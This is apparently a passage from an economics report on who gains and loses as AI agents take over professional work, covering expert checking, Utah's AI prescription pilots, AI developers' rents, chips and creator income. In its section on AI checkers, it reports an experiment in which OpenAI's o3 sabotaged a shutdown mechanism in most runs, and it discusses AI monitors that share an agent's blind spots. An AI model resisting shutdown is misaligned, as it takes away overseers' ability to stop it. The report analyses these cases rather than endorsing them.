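A future shortage of experts would help today's experts, who would face less competition, and hurt the young people who never get the training. Fewer young people now work in exposed occupations, which is consistent with a coming shortage, but a few years of low hiring can't show how much expertise there will be in 2040. It is also unclear how much of a senior lawyer's judgment comes from years of drafting routine contracts, and how much a junior could learn faster with an agent's help.

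The second threat is what Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. When an expert corrects an agent's draft, the correction can become training data for the next agent. Suppose each recorded correction reduces the future earnings of a profession with 10,000 members by $100 in total, spread evenly. An expert who is paid $40 for a correction loses only one cent from it, so each expert gains by accepting the work. But if all 10,000 make one correction, each earns $40 and loses $100.

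If the employer keeps the recorded corrections, the expert's knowledge becomes the firm's asset. In the model, this is the most direct way income shifts from credentialed workers to asset owners. The shift is slower in fields where the problems keep changing, such as tax law, because last year's corrections are less useful for this year's rules.

### Can AI check AI?

Checks would no longer depend on scarce experts if a second AI system could do them. Catalini and colleagues warn that relying on such a system creates false confidence. Two systems that learned from similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, so the checker may accept the agent's mistakes. In their equations, this greatly increases the rate at which agents drift from what people want, but they assume the size of the increase rather than estimate it.

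Blind spots that an AI checker shares with the agent can be dangerous without protecting the expert's job. Suppose the agent makes an error in 2% of contracts. An AI checker that misses 10% of those errors leaves 0.2% of contracts with an undetected error. If shared blind spots make it miss 35%, it leaves 0.7%, over three times as many. A human check is worth $40 only if that rate is above 0.8%, so it isn't worth buying in either case. The expert stays in demand only if the AI checker misses more than 40% of the errors.

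The paper's evidence about AI behavior comes from earlier models. In one experiment it cites, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs while working on math problems. This shows that agents can pursue a measurable goal in ways nobody wanted, but it doesn't show how often another model would fail to notice such behavior.

Shared blind spots are less of a problem when the checker works differently from the agent. A program that verifies mathematical proofs follows fixed rules, so it rejects an invalid step even if the step looks plausible. Software tests also follow fixed rules, but they catch only the problems somebody thought to test for. Catalini and colleagues give the example of code that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. Their doubts about AI checkers are most convincing for work without an outside test, such as deciding whether a market report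 answers the question the client should have asked.

### Which skills gain

Catalini and colleagues expect that the work left for people will be difficult. If checking a contract takes more expertise than drafting it, Autor and Thompson's findings suggest that hourly pay will rise. But if the firm can reduce the check to a 20-point checklist, more people qualify and pay falls.

Autor and Thompson also point out that the same task can be expert work in one occupation and routine in another. Basic statistics, for example, may be expert work for a market research analyst but routine for a statistician, so an agent that takes it over could lower the analyst's pay and raise the statistician's.

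In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) distinguishes skills that AI can learn from records from "first-personal" skills, which come from living through a situation. A teacher uses first-personal skill to notice that a student has stopped following the lesson. In Wong's model, AI has no first-personal skill because no record contains the experience behind it. Some tasks need both kinds of skill, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so no amount of one can make up for having none of the other. AI therefore can't do these tasks, however cheap computing becomes.

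As AI takes over some tasks, spending shifts toward the tasks people still do, and pay for first-personal skill rises. Pay for knowledge that AI can learn from records falls at first and then recovers, because people still use that knowledge in the remaining tasks. A nurse, for example, needs to know pharmacology and to sense when a patient is frightened.

Wong rated 746 occupations by how much they involve caring for, persuading and coordinating people. Occupations with more of this relational work were more exposed to AI, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.54 across three exposure measures. This is mostly because professional jobs tend to be both relational and intellectually complex. After accounting for complexity, the association shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.22. Exposure measures therefore put registered nurses and elementary school teachers close to office clerks and paralegals, although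 Wong expects AI to affect the two groups very differently.

But relational jobs aren't necessarily safe. Customer service representatives score high on Wong's relational index, yet Wong opens with an IKEA chatbot that was soon resolving 47% of customer inquiries. IKEA retrained 8,500 call center workers as interior design consultants, which supports the idea that people can move to more personal work, but the chatbot still took over much of the original job.

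Wong also cites an experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than consultants without AI to get the right answer on a task that involved understanding a company's internal dynamics. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this may be a limit of an old model and not a permanent one.

Catalini and colleagues expect the boundary to keep moving, because AI can learn a task once somebody finds a way to measure it. They suggest that much of human intuition may come from data nobody has recorded yet. If cameras can capture what the teacher notices in the classroom, the protection that Wong considers permanent will not last.

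Even if Wong is right, the gains wouldn't depend on credentials. Nurses and teachers would gain, but so could home care aides without degrees, while paralegals would lose.

### Skill and permission to sign

How much a license adds to a professional's fee depends on how often agents make mistakes. Suppose the law requires an expert to check and sign every contract in the earlier example. If the error rate is 3%, the firm would pay for the check even without the law. At 0.1%, the firm pays $40 to avoid an expected loss of $5, so the law adds $35 to the cost of each contract.

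If the fee stays at $40 but the expert now signs after a one-minute look, which takes less than $1 worth of time, over $39 of the fee is rent, which the client pays for permission rather than skill. As agents improve, clients and software companies therefore have more to gain from changing the law.

### Utah's prescribing pilots, stage by stage

Utah has started to make such changes for prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period. The agency that regulates the industry must agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

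In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, as the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signaled that it would not intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's system to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, but not to start new treatments or handle controlled substances. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label, and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. The system sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. The agreement reduces physicians' role in three stages.

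| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The legal change comes between the first and second stages, when a renewal no longer needs a physician's approval to take effect. Most of the reduction in physicians' work comes in the third stage. An AI model reviews every interaction. If 100,000 patients each renew one prescription, physicians review about 6,000 to 11,000 of those renewals, plus any difficult cases that the system refers.

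About three months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, according to the state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians still had to authorize the decisions the software prepared. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits either. An outside team that tried to attack the system found potential vulnerabilities.

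Even so, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirms. The board wanted the state to halt the pilot, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). Either concern for patients or a wish to protect physicians' work could explain the objection.

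Utah went further in October 2026, when it let Nolla Health's AI issue initial prescriptions for acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. The system chooses from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla needs advance approval for fewer patients than Doctronic, even though it makes the original treatment decision. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four such pilots.

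These permissions are temporary. Doctronic's lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and the state can end it at any time. But the state hopes to use the results to persuade legislators. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department is the one that "draws and redraws those lines all the time."

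### Who collects the license income

Doctronic's agreement lets a physician be the named prescriber for a renewal without dealing with the patient. The state promises not to discipline physicians for this alone. One physician's license can therefore cover thousands of renewals, and the company can choose from more than 100 physicians in Utah. It can easily replace a physician who asks for a much higher fee.

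Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, so 100,000 renewals bring in $400,000. If physicians review 10% of them, spend three minutes on each, and earn $150 an hour, they receive $75,000, or 19% of the revenue. The remaining $325,000 has to cover identity checks, computing, insurance and other costs before the company makes a profit. Reviewing every renewal would cost $750,000, more than the company takes in.

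Patients may gain more than the company does. A $4 renewal costs $35 less than Doctronic's $39 video visit with a physician. But according to Doctronic's proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. Clinicians who did this without charging save time under the pilot and lose no income.

Professionals would keep more of the money if the law limited how many decisions each of them could sign for. With a limit of 1,000 renewals per physician, 100,000 renewals would need 100 physicians to sign, whereas a handful might be enough without the limit. If only licensed professionals could own the company, they would also receive its profit, but as owners rather than workers.

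Part of a professional's fee also pays for bearing risk. The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic and makes the company cover claims against the state agencies involved. Catalini and colleagues expect the best experts to gather in a few firms with enough money to guarantee their agents' work. Size helps because a larger firm can predict its error rate more accurately. If 0.1% of contracts contain a $5,000 error, a firm that produces 1,000 contracts expects one error but has about a one-in-four chance of two or more. A firm that produces a million expects 1,000 errors and will usually be within 6% of that number, so it can build the cost into its price.

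Small firms can get the same stability by buying insurance, unless they all use the same agent. A single flaw in that agent could cause thousands of errors at once, and an insurer would need large reserves to pay for them. Much of what clients used to pay a professional for taking responsibility would then go to whoever supplies the reserves.

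## Who keeps the savings when work becomes cheap

Suppose a professional service sells for $100, all of which goes to the people who do the work. With agents, the same service costs $10 in computing and $20 in human checking. Labor income falls by $80, of which $10 pays for computing and $70 is savings that someone keeps.

If service firms compete with each other and so do AI developers, the price drops to $30 and customers save $70. If only one developer has an agent that can do the work, it can charge service firms up to $80, because they would otherwise pay people $100. If agents are cheap but customers can't easily leave their service firm, the firm can keep charging $100.

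| Who has market power | Price | Checker's pay | Paid to AI developer | Service firm's profit | Customer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $30 | $20 | $10 | $0 | $70 |
| AI developer | $100 | $20 | $80 | $0 | $0 |
| Service firm | $100 | $20 | $10 | $70 | $0 |

Workers lose the same amount in every row, so a fall in professional pay is no evidence that owners have gained.

Pass-through is the part of a cost saving that reaches customers as a lower price:

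pass-through = fall in price / fall in cost

Sellers pass on 100% of the saving to customers in the first row and none in the other two. Most real markets are somewhere in between. Even a monopolist usually lowers its price when its costs fall, because customers who were not worth serving before become profitable. If the demand curve is a straight line, the monopolist passes on half of the saving, or $35 of the $70.

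Pass-through also takes time. The first firm to use agents can keep most of the $70, since its rivals still have costs of $100 and can't charge less. Once they have agents too, competition pushes the price toward $30.

### The scarce complement

Complements are things that are more useful together. The service needs computing, an AI model, a checker, information about the customer's problem and a customer who trusts the firm. The gain goes to whoever controls the complement that is hardest to replace. An internet connection is also necessary, but a provider that demanded $70 for it would lose the business to a competitor.

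The next-best alternative limits what the owner of a scarce complement can charge. Suppose a second AI model also uses $10 of computing but makes more mistakes, so its work needs $35 of checking instead of $20. The service then costs $45 with the second model and $30 with the first, so the first developer can charge up to $15 above its costs. If the second model improves until its work needs only $22 of checking, the first developer can add at most $2.

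If checkers are scarce, they can charge more than $20, and part of the saving stays with labor.

### Chips and electricity

Chips provide the clearest evidence of a scarce complement. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used for AI, took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Supplying its products cost about a quarter of that, and research and other operating expenses took another 8%. That left $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue, as operating income. Some of this income is a return on earlier research that could have failed, but much of it is probably economic rent.

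Even so, this rent is small next to the $70. Chips and other equipment account for around 80% of the cost of a data center (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). If NVIDIA received all of that 80%, its operating income would be about $5 of the $10 computing bill.

Chip owners could get much more if chips ran short. Suppose there are only enough chips for one million services a year. Three million customers would buy at $30, but only one million would pay $60 or more, so the price settles at $60. Even if developers and service firms compete hard, the extra $30 goes to whoever has the chips.

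High profits encourage companies to build more capacity, though new chip factories are expensive and take years to build. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), NVIDIA has raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion and expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after product costs) to slip from about 75% to 71–72% next quarter. The lower margin could reflect higher costs or a different product mix as well as competition.

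Electricity may become a bottleneck too. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, lists power generation, grid connections and specialized data centers as possible sources of market power. A company with a grid connection could earn a rent while its rivals wait for theirs. The brief describes a future risk and doesn't measure what anyone earns now.

The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion worth of NVIDIA's products last quarter, and the OECD cites a forecast that the five largest US technology firms will invest $660 billion in 2026. These companies are spending now in the hope that AI will earn money later. To that extent, NVIDIA's profit comes from their investors and did not require anyone's salary to fall.

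### Models

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines whether one or a few developers will dominate the market for large AI models. The same model can serve many industries, and a developer with more customers can spread the cost of training over more tasks.

Suppose training costs $1 billion and each task takes $10 of computing. A developer that sells 100 million tasks breaks even at a price of $20. If two developers split that market, each has to charge $30. But if their models are equally good, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls to $10 and each loses $1 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra judged the market to be close to it in September 2024, when many observers thought leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

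Developers can't sustain such losses forever. Korinek and Vipra compare them to digital platforms, many of which lost money for years until a few survivors earned monopoly rents. How many developers can survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than earnings. If developers together earn $10 billion a year after running costs and each must spend $1 billion on training, ten can cover their costs. If training costs then triple every year while total earnings double, only six can do so after one year, four after two and two after three.

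Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year, but they do not predict whether earnings will keep up. They also expect a leading developer to benefit from using its best model to build the next one. But network effects, which helped social networks become dominant, are weak here because a chatbot does not become much more useful as more people use it.

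So far, competition among model developers has increased. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number of developers with the best model at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and a model typically stays the best at its price for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

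But that is the price per token, and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80% but an agent uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

### Three months behind

Open-weight models limit what leading developers can charge. Anyone can download and run such a model, so many companies can offer the same one and compete on price. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far back one has to go to find a publicly available closed model that scored the same as a given open-weight model on a combined index of AI tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

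The gap shows no clear trend. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days when DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025, and 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka notes that developers may also have better models they haven't released.

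*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's October launch prices as $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes. At those prices, the market report that costs $52 with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $13, if both models used the same number of tokens. The research firm should choose Fable over Kimi only if the extra $39 saves the person who checks the report, at $37 an hour, a little over an hour of work.

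A three-month lead can still be profitable. The developer quickly loses its advantage on any particular ability, but it can earn a new rent with each better model as long as customers benefit from the improvement. Once agents write market reports that need almost no checking, a better model saves customers little, so they choose the cheapest adequate one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that recent open-weight models can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They write that it would be disastrous for the leading developers' margins if models became a commodity.

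Some companies want models to be cheap. Korinek and Vipra write that Meta gave Llama away partly because it earns its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its main business. Chip makers also benefit from cheap models, because customers who pay less for models can afford more computing. The chip maker NVIDIA has agreed to acquire Hugging Face, whose website is a major source of open-weight models.

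### What a leading developer earns

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing shows revenue of $16.3 billion and adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, a margin of 10%, Tully reports. The adjusted figure excludes pay in shares, which is a cost to existing owners and income for employees. It also excludes the main cause of the $80.7 billion net loss that Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had to record a higher value for notes that investors could convert into shares, because its shares had become more valuable.

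In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in more than two dollars for each dollar, with $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs. These figures no longer fit Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until prices fall to cost. Anthropic can evidently charge well above the cost of running its models, even with cheaper models available.

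But much of that money goes to suppliers. Nearly half of the second quarter's revenue paid for computing, and Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion more, though Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion, which equals nine and a half years of revenue at the second quarter's pace. If the price of AI falls faster than Anthropic's sales grow, its shareholders will bear the loss, and the company will still owe the cloud companies.

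### Profits and share prices

A high share price doesn't mean that owners have already received the savings from agents. It reflects the income that investors expect over many years. In a simple model,

value = next year's profit / (required return − growth rate)

If a company will make $10 next year, investors require an 8% return, and they expect profits to grow 5% a year, the company is worth $333. If they lower their growth forecast to 4.55%, its value drops to $290, a loss of 13%, though next year's profit is still $10.

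NVIDIA's shares fell by about 13% after it announced record results in November 2026, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). An accounting investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and leadership changes at the company may have contributed. Unless the investigation leads to a correction of those results, NVIDIA earned more than ever in a quarter when its shareholders lost wealth.

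The gap between value and income is much wider for Anthropic. In October, people expected its listing to value the company at $1.8 to $2.0 trillion, over 500 times its annualized adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026. To be worth $1.8 trillion at a more ordinary 25 times annual profit, Anthropic would have to earn $72 billion a year. Early shareholders can become rich by selling at such a price, but the money comes from new shareholders. Whether Anthropic ever earns that much depends on how much of the savings from agents it can keep.

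### Data that others can't get

Proprietary data could give its owner a share of the $70. Korinek and Vipra expect developers to run out of good public text, which would favor large technology companies with their own stores of emails, searches and documents. They also cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawler. Traditional companies have useful data too, such as a manufacturer's records of its machines and product defects.

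Suppose a research firm has 20 years of sales figures from its clients. An agent that uses them makes fewer mistakes, so checking its work costs $5 per service instead of $20. The data is therefore worth up to $15 per service. If three firms have similar data and compete for the same customers, they will have to pass most of that saving on to customers through lower prices.

The data's value may also be temporary. Developers can replace some real data with synthetic data by spending more on computing to generate it. And data that helps train a model isn't always needed to use it. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who distinguishes training data, which mainly affects who can enter a market, from the input data a model needs for a particular task. A client's latest sales figures, for example, are input data. The research firm can't substitute last year's figures, and the client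 may give the new ones to another firm.

News publishers have blocked access to their data and filed lawsuits, which indicates that data owners expect to be paid. But there is far less evidence about earnings from data than about earnings from chips.

### Rent from graduates' knowledge

Tholen sees the main winners among owners of infrastructure. In his account, an AI system earns rent like a building but also does work, because it has absorbed the knowledge that graduates used to sell. He thinks its owners charge for access rather than taking wages from graduates directly, and that this keeps the gains from spreading through the economy, where workers might have secured a share.

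Three barriers are supposed to protect AI companies' income. Building leading models and data centers takes more money than most competitors have. Customers pay for access through subscriptions and online interfaces instead of buying the system, which makes it hard to leave. The companies also keep their models and training data private.

Chips fit this argument well, since nearly every developer has to buy from NVIDIA. Cloud computing fits it to some extent, as three companies had 74% of the market in 2023, according to the OECD. Models fit it badly. Users of an open-weight model that is three months behind avoid two of the barriers, because they don't have to pay for training and the weights are public.

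Switching is also easy in simple cases. Willison ran Kimi with a tool that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's interface, so trying another model took little more than changing the address and model name. Switching would be harder for a bank that has connected agents to its customer records and tested them for security. The OECD expects such integration to raise switching costs, and warns that companies that offer both cloud services and AI models may favor their own products.

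Srnicek, another critic of the technology industry, pointed out that many AI companies were losing money, which is a problem for a theory of rent. Tholen replied that they were still building the asset. Anthropic's recent operating profit makes this reply more plausible. But rent in Tholen's sense doesn't require unusually high profits, which weakens the claim that owners capture the gains. If a developer charges $11 for access to an agent that costs $10 to run, it collects this kind of rent, but $69 of the saving goes to somebody else.

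### Firms that adopt agents

Firms that use agents can keep some of the saving if their customers have reasons to stay. Suppose explaining its business to a new firm would take a customer $25 worth of time per service. If other firms charge $30, the current firm can charge up to $55. At that price, it makes a profit of $25 per service and passes 64% of the saving on to the customer.

A customer can also stop using a service firm altogether. If a food company can run the market research agent itself and have an employee check the report, the research firm can't charge much more than that would cost. That leaves the firm to sell what the food company can't easily reproduce, such as data on competitors or a reputation that convinces investors.

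In the short run, who keeps the savings depends on the contract. A consultant who bills by the hour automatically passes the saving on to the client when the work takes fewer hours. One who charges a fixed fee keeps it until the contract ends or the client asks for a discount. Many clients know what agents can do, so the discount may come soon.

Profit margins are a misleading measure of who keeps the savings. Suppose a firm charges $110 for a service that costs it $100, then cuts the price to $40 when the cost falls to $30. It has passed the whole $70 saving on to customers and still makes $10 per service, but its profit margin has risen from 9% to 25%. A good study would track costs, prices and quality at the same firms before and after they adopt agents. It would also need to cover firms without agents, which may have cut their prices to keep up.

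There is little direct evidence of this kind. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) finds that AI's effect on competition depends heavily on the industry, a firm's size and abilities, and its access to inputs such as data. This finding fits the captive-customer example, but the paper doesn't give an average pass-through.

Who benefits most varies by case. Doctronic's patients may gain more than the company does, while at PwC Australia the main winners seem to be the remaining partners. Rising corporate profits in the United States don't show who keeps the savings, because the totals include firms that hardly use AI.

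### Cheaper services and real income

Competition can pass most of the $70 on to consumers, most of whom are also workers. Workers' real income, meaning what their money can buy, can therefore rise while their money income falls.

Suppose the people who lose $80 of work find other jobs that pay $40 for the same time, so workers as a group earn $40 less. If they are also the customers, they are $30 better off if the price of the service falls from $100 to $30, and $40 worse off if it stays at $100. They break even if the price falls by $40, which is a pass-through of 57% ($40 of the possible $70).

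This changes if workers buy only half of the services and people who live on capital income buy the rest. Workers then get only $35 of the saving, even with full pass-through, and end up $5 worse off. Barr similarly says competition is important for broadly shared gains but would not reduce inequality by itself.

Many professional services are also sold to businesses. A cheaper market report helps the food company first, and shoppers benefit only if the food company lowers its prices. If the research firm and the food company each pass on 80% of their savings, shoppers get 64% of the original $70 saving, or about $45. The fall in AI prices that the OECD measures is even further from households, because it benefits the firms that buy AI.

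Many people benefit from lower prices, but the lost income is concentrated among fewer workers. If a tenth of everyone's spending goes to services that become 70% cheaper, the cost of living falls by 7%. A nurse whose pay stays the same can then buy 7.5% more, and a manager whose pay falls by 5% can still buy about 2% more. An analyst who loses 80% of their pay can buy 78% less, even with the lower prices.

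## How income is distributed among people with audiences

Analysts who lose work to agents could try to earn a living from an audience, for example by starting a newsletter. A few would earn far more than before, but most would earn less, because audience income goes mainly to a small number of people. The top 50 creators on Forbes's 2026 list earned $1.02 billion, of which the YouTuber MrBeast made $300 million, according to Everything-PR's *Forbes Top Creators 2026* (2026). The other 49 averaged $14.7 million. Most of the data in this section are older, from before AI agents could have had much effect on creators' earnings.

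### Why small leads become large ones

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how slightly better performers can earn vastly more. Suppose one analyst's reports are worth 10% more than another's. The better analyst might earn 10% more, but can't write everybody's reports, so both have work. Now suppose they run competing newsletters for the same 50,000 readers, each of whom wants only one. The better newsletter is worth $110 a year to each reader and the other is worth $100. An extra copy costs almost nothing, so the weaker writer can cut the price nearly to zero, but the better writer can still charge $10 more and win every reader. The better writer makes $500,000 a year and the other makes almost nothing. (Real readers have different tastes, which leaves room for a second newsletter, especially a specialized one.)

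Rosen's explanation assumes that people can tell which work is better. The economist Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that stars can emerge even among equally talented performers. People enjoy music more if they know the artist's other songs and can discuss them with friends. This gives them a reason to choose an artist others already follow, so a lead that began by luck can grow.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how much other people's choices matter. The researchers let 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the other participants at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.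 Every count started at zero.

The gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Songs that the group without counts judged best rarely did badly, and those it judged worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers listed songs in order of downloads instead of at random, the gap widened and success became harder to predict.

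A list ordered by popularity is a simple recommendation system, so the experiment suggests how a platform could strengthen an early lead. But quality still matters once people pay attention. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the data and found that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers secretly reversed the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

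An early lead may help more than an early setback hurts. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment with more than 100,000 comments on a website. Comments that were randomly given an extra upvote at the start attracted more upvotes later. Comments that were randomly given a downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough upvotes to cancel them out.

### Measuring concentration with the Pareto formula

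High incomes often follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people who earn more than *x* is proportional to *x* to the power of −*a*. The number *a* is the tail index, and a lower index means more concentration. If a whole group follows this distribution and *a* is above one, then

income share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

| Tail index | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top tenth | How much rarer people become when income is ten times higher |
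|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 1,000 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 32 times |
| 1.2 | 46% | 68% | 16 times |

In *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space*, de Vries and Toda (2020) estimated tail indexes from household surveys in 52 countries. The median was 3.35 for labor income and 1.46 for capital income. A lower index means income is more concentrated at the top, so capital income is much more concentrated than labor income.

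In a simple model of how attention spreads, each new viewer picks a creator at random with probability γ and otherwise favors creators in proportion to the attention they already have. The tail index of attention is then 1/(1 − γ). If half of viewers choose at random, the index is 2 and the top 1% of creators get 10% of all attention. If a fifth do, the index is 1.25 and the top 1% get 40%.

### Patreon earnings by platform

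*"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) is the most detailed study of creators' earnings by platform. It uses data from Patreon, where fans pay creators for extra material. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so most creators find their paying fans on other platforms. Strauss and colleagues bought Patreon's earnings data for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024, kept the creators who used at most one other platform, and fitted a power law to the higher earnings in each platform group.

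The paper reports exponents of about 2 for creators' earnings and about 1.5 for capital income, and concludes that creators' earnings resemble capital income more than labor income. But the two figures are on different scales. The creators' exponent describes the density of the distribution, meaning how common it is to earn close to a given amount. The capital income figure is a tail index, which describes how common it is to earn more than a given amount. For the same distribution, the tail index is exactly one lower than the density exponent, as a footnote in the paper implies, so the creators' tail index is about 1.

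| Creators' other platform | Density exponent, 2024 | Tail index | Median monthly Patreon earnings, all three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1.80 | 0.80 | $47 |
| Instagram | 1.84 | 0.84 | $59 |
| Twitch | 1.93 | 0.93 | $46 |
| Facebook | 1.94 | 0.94 | $47 |
| None | 2.24 | 1.24 | $57 |
| Twitter/X | 2.35 | 1.35 | $72 |

At an index of one or less, the Pareto formula no longer applies, and the share of the top 1% depends on the size of the group. At an index of exactly one, the second-ranked creator earns roughly half as much as the first, the third roughly a third as much, and so on. The top 1% would then receive 53% of the income among 10,000 creators and 68% among a million.

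Actual Patreon earnings are less concentrated than the exponents imply. Among creators on YouTube, the power law starts at around $50 a month and covers nearly half of them, or about 6,800 people in 2024. With a tail index of 0.8, the highest earner in that group should make about $3 million a month, but the highest earner in any of the three years made $87,802. Strauss and colleagues note that the very top earners fall below the fitted line on most platforms. The exponents still describe earnings between $50 and a few thousand dollars well.

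The low exponents also don't fit the study's explanation. Strauss and colleagues use the model of random and popularity-driven choices to argue that recommendation algorithms favor creators who are already popular. In that model the tail index can't fall below one, even if nobody chooses at random, but four of the six estimates are below one. Their 2025 abstract treated algorithms as the cause of the inequality, but the July 2026 revision calls them one plausible cause among several. Fans on some platforms may be more willing to pay. For example, 58% of the Twitter/X creators in 2024 made adult content, compared with 12% of the YouTube creators.

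Between 2021 and 2024, Instagram's exponent fell from about 2.1 to 1.84 while the platform relied more and more on recommendations. But the number of Instagram creators in the data also grew by 43%, and other ways of estimating the 2024 exponent give different results.

The sample leaves out everyone who made $10 or less in the month and anyone who uses two or more other platforms, which probably excludes many of the most professional creators. The earnings figures don't include advertising or sponsorship income. About a third of Patreon creators hide their earnings, and bigger creators are more likely to do so, so the researchers estimated the missing amounts from numbers of paying members and other data. Their estimates are off by $81 a month on average, more than the median creator earned on any of the platforms, although large earners may account for much of the error.

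Payments on Twitch, a live video platform, suggest that this kind of inequality can arise without a sophisticated recommendation algorithm. Houssard, Pilati and colleagues (2023), in *Monetization in online streaming platforms*, studied leaked payments to Twitch's 10,000 highest-paid streamers from August 2019 to October 2021. They write that the site had no recommendation algorithm beyond simple random suggestions. Payments over the period ranged from $23,520 to $9.5 million. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and 1 if one person earns everything, was 0.57 within this group. A Pareto distribution with that coefficient has a tail index of about 1.4.

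Twitch streamers with larger audiences also earned less per subscriber. Among the top 1,000, streamers with twice as many subscribers typically had only about 74% more revenue, so income was somewhat less concentrated than audiences.

### Where the 21% and 62% come from

Articles about creators often state that the top 1% receive 21% of the money and the top 10% receive 62%. Bonenkamp (2026), in *Creator economy income and revenue distribution statistics (2026)*, repeats both figures without naming their source. They come from CreatorIQ's *The State of Creator Compensation*, which uses the company's own data on 14,400 creators paid in 2025 through the software it sells to brands for managing and paying creators. According to a company blog post, the figures cover flat payments from a subset of its brands and agencies. They therefore exclude subscriptions, the platforms' own payments and any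 sponsorship that a brand paid for in another way.

Creators in these data received an average of $11,400 and a median of $3,000. The top 1%, or 144 creators, averaged about $240,000. The January 2026 press release, *Top 10% of Creators Earned 62% of Payments in 2025*, describes the $11,400 average as "per campaign", but the report itself doesn't.

CreatorIQ presents the figures as evidence of growing inequality, because the top tenth received only 53% of payments in 2023 and the top 1% only 15%. The increases may mainly show that brands started to hire many small creators. The number of creators in CreatorIQ's campaigns grew by 183% in a year, while total payments grew by 59%, so the average payment per creator fell by 44%. If 183 newcomers with tiny payments join 100 existing creators, the top tenth grows from 10 people to 28, and its share rises sharply even if every existing creator earns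 the same as before.

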